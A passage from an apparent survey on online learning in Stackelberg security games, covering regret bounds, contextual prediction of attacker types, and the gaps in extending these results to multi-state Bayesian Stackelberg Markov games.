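The leader can avoid the trap by being less predictable. *Learning in Auctions* (2015) adds random noise to the record of past attackers before computing the best policy. With $K$ known types, this limits the average regret per round over $T$ rounds to $2\sqrt{K/T}$, whatever order the types arrive in. The method must compute a best commitment in each round, which is NP-hard in general.

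### Predicting the type from the situation

A defender often has clues about who will attack next, such as a wildlife ranger's motion sensor data and camera footage. Balcan and colleagues study a leader that sees such a clue, called the context, before it commits to a strategy. The leader knows every type's payoffs and has a list of possible rules that link contexts to types, one of which is always right. It learns the attacker's type after each round.

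Balcan and colleagues' method keeps all the rules that fit the evidence so far. It then chooses the policy that minimizes the worst-case sum of immediate and future losses. They call this minimized total the Stackelberg-Littlestone dimension and prove that no deterministic method can guarantee less regret.

In one of their examples, there are three contexts and three types. Each context is paired with a different type, but the leader doesn't know the pairing. It earns 1 if its action matches the type and 0 otherwise. At the first context, its best strategy is to choose uniformly at random among its three actions, which loses 2/3 on average. At the second, two types remain and it loses 1/2 on average. At the third, it knows the type and loses nothing. The total regret is 7/6, even if the same three contexts then recur forever.

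Predicting the type can also be unnecessary. Balcan and colleagues construct a game in which the leader cannot learn to predict the type, but types that are hard to tell apart call for the same policy, so the leader can play perfectly without learning anything. A defender should therefore focus on distinctions that would change its policy. The main limitation is that one of the leader's rules must be exactly right, so the results don't cover an attacker whose type is partly random.

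### What is missing for games with many states

These learning results are for repeated one-step games, while a BSMG has states that change. Extending them is easy when only the leader affects the next state and the prior is the same in every state, because the value of a stationary policy is still linear in $\theta$. A leader that knows the payoffs can then pool the attacks from all the states to estimate the prior. An error in that estimate reduces the leader's value by at most the bound for a one-step game divided by $1 - \gamma$.

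*No-Regret Learning in Dynamic Stackelberg Games* (Lauffer, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2022) gives a no-regret method for games in which both players can affect the next state. In its example, park rangers have a limited patrol budget, and poaching does more harm in the mating season. The leader doesn't know the follower's payoffs, but knows that they are a weighted sum of known features. Each reply from the follower rules out some possible weights. The regret doesn't depend on the number of states, because the follower's payoffs are the same in every state and the leader can apply what it learns in one to the others.

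That result depends on having a single follower with fixed payoffs who cares only about the current step. None of the methods above covers a full BSMG, which has several attacker types, payoffs and priors that vary by state, and attackers who plan ahead. Priors that vary by state are a particular problem because the leader's policy determines where it collects evidence. A defender who stops using MySQL because it seems dangerous will no longer see who attacks it, and won't notice if those attackers leave.
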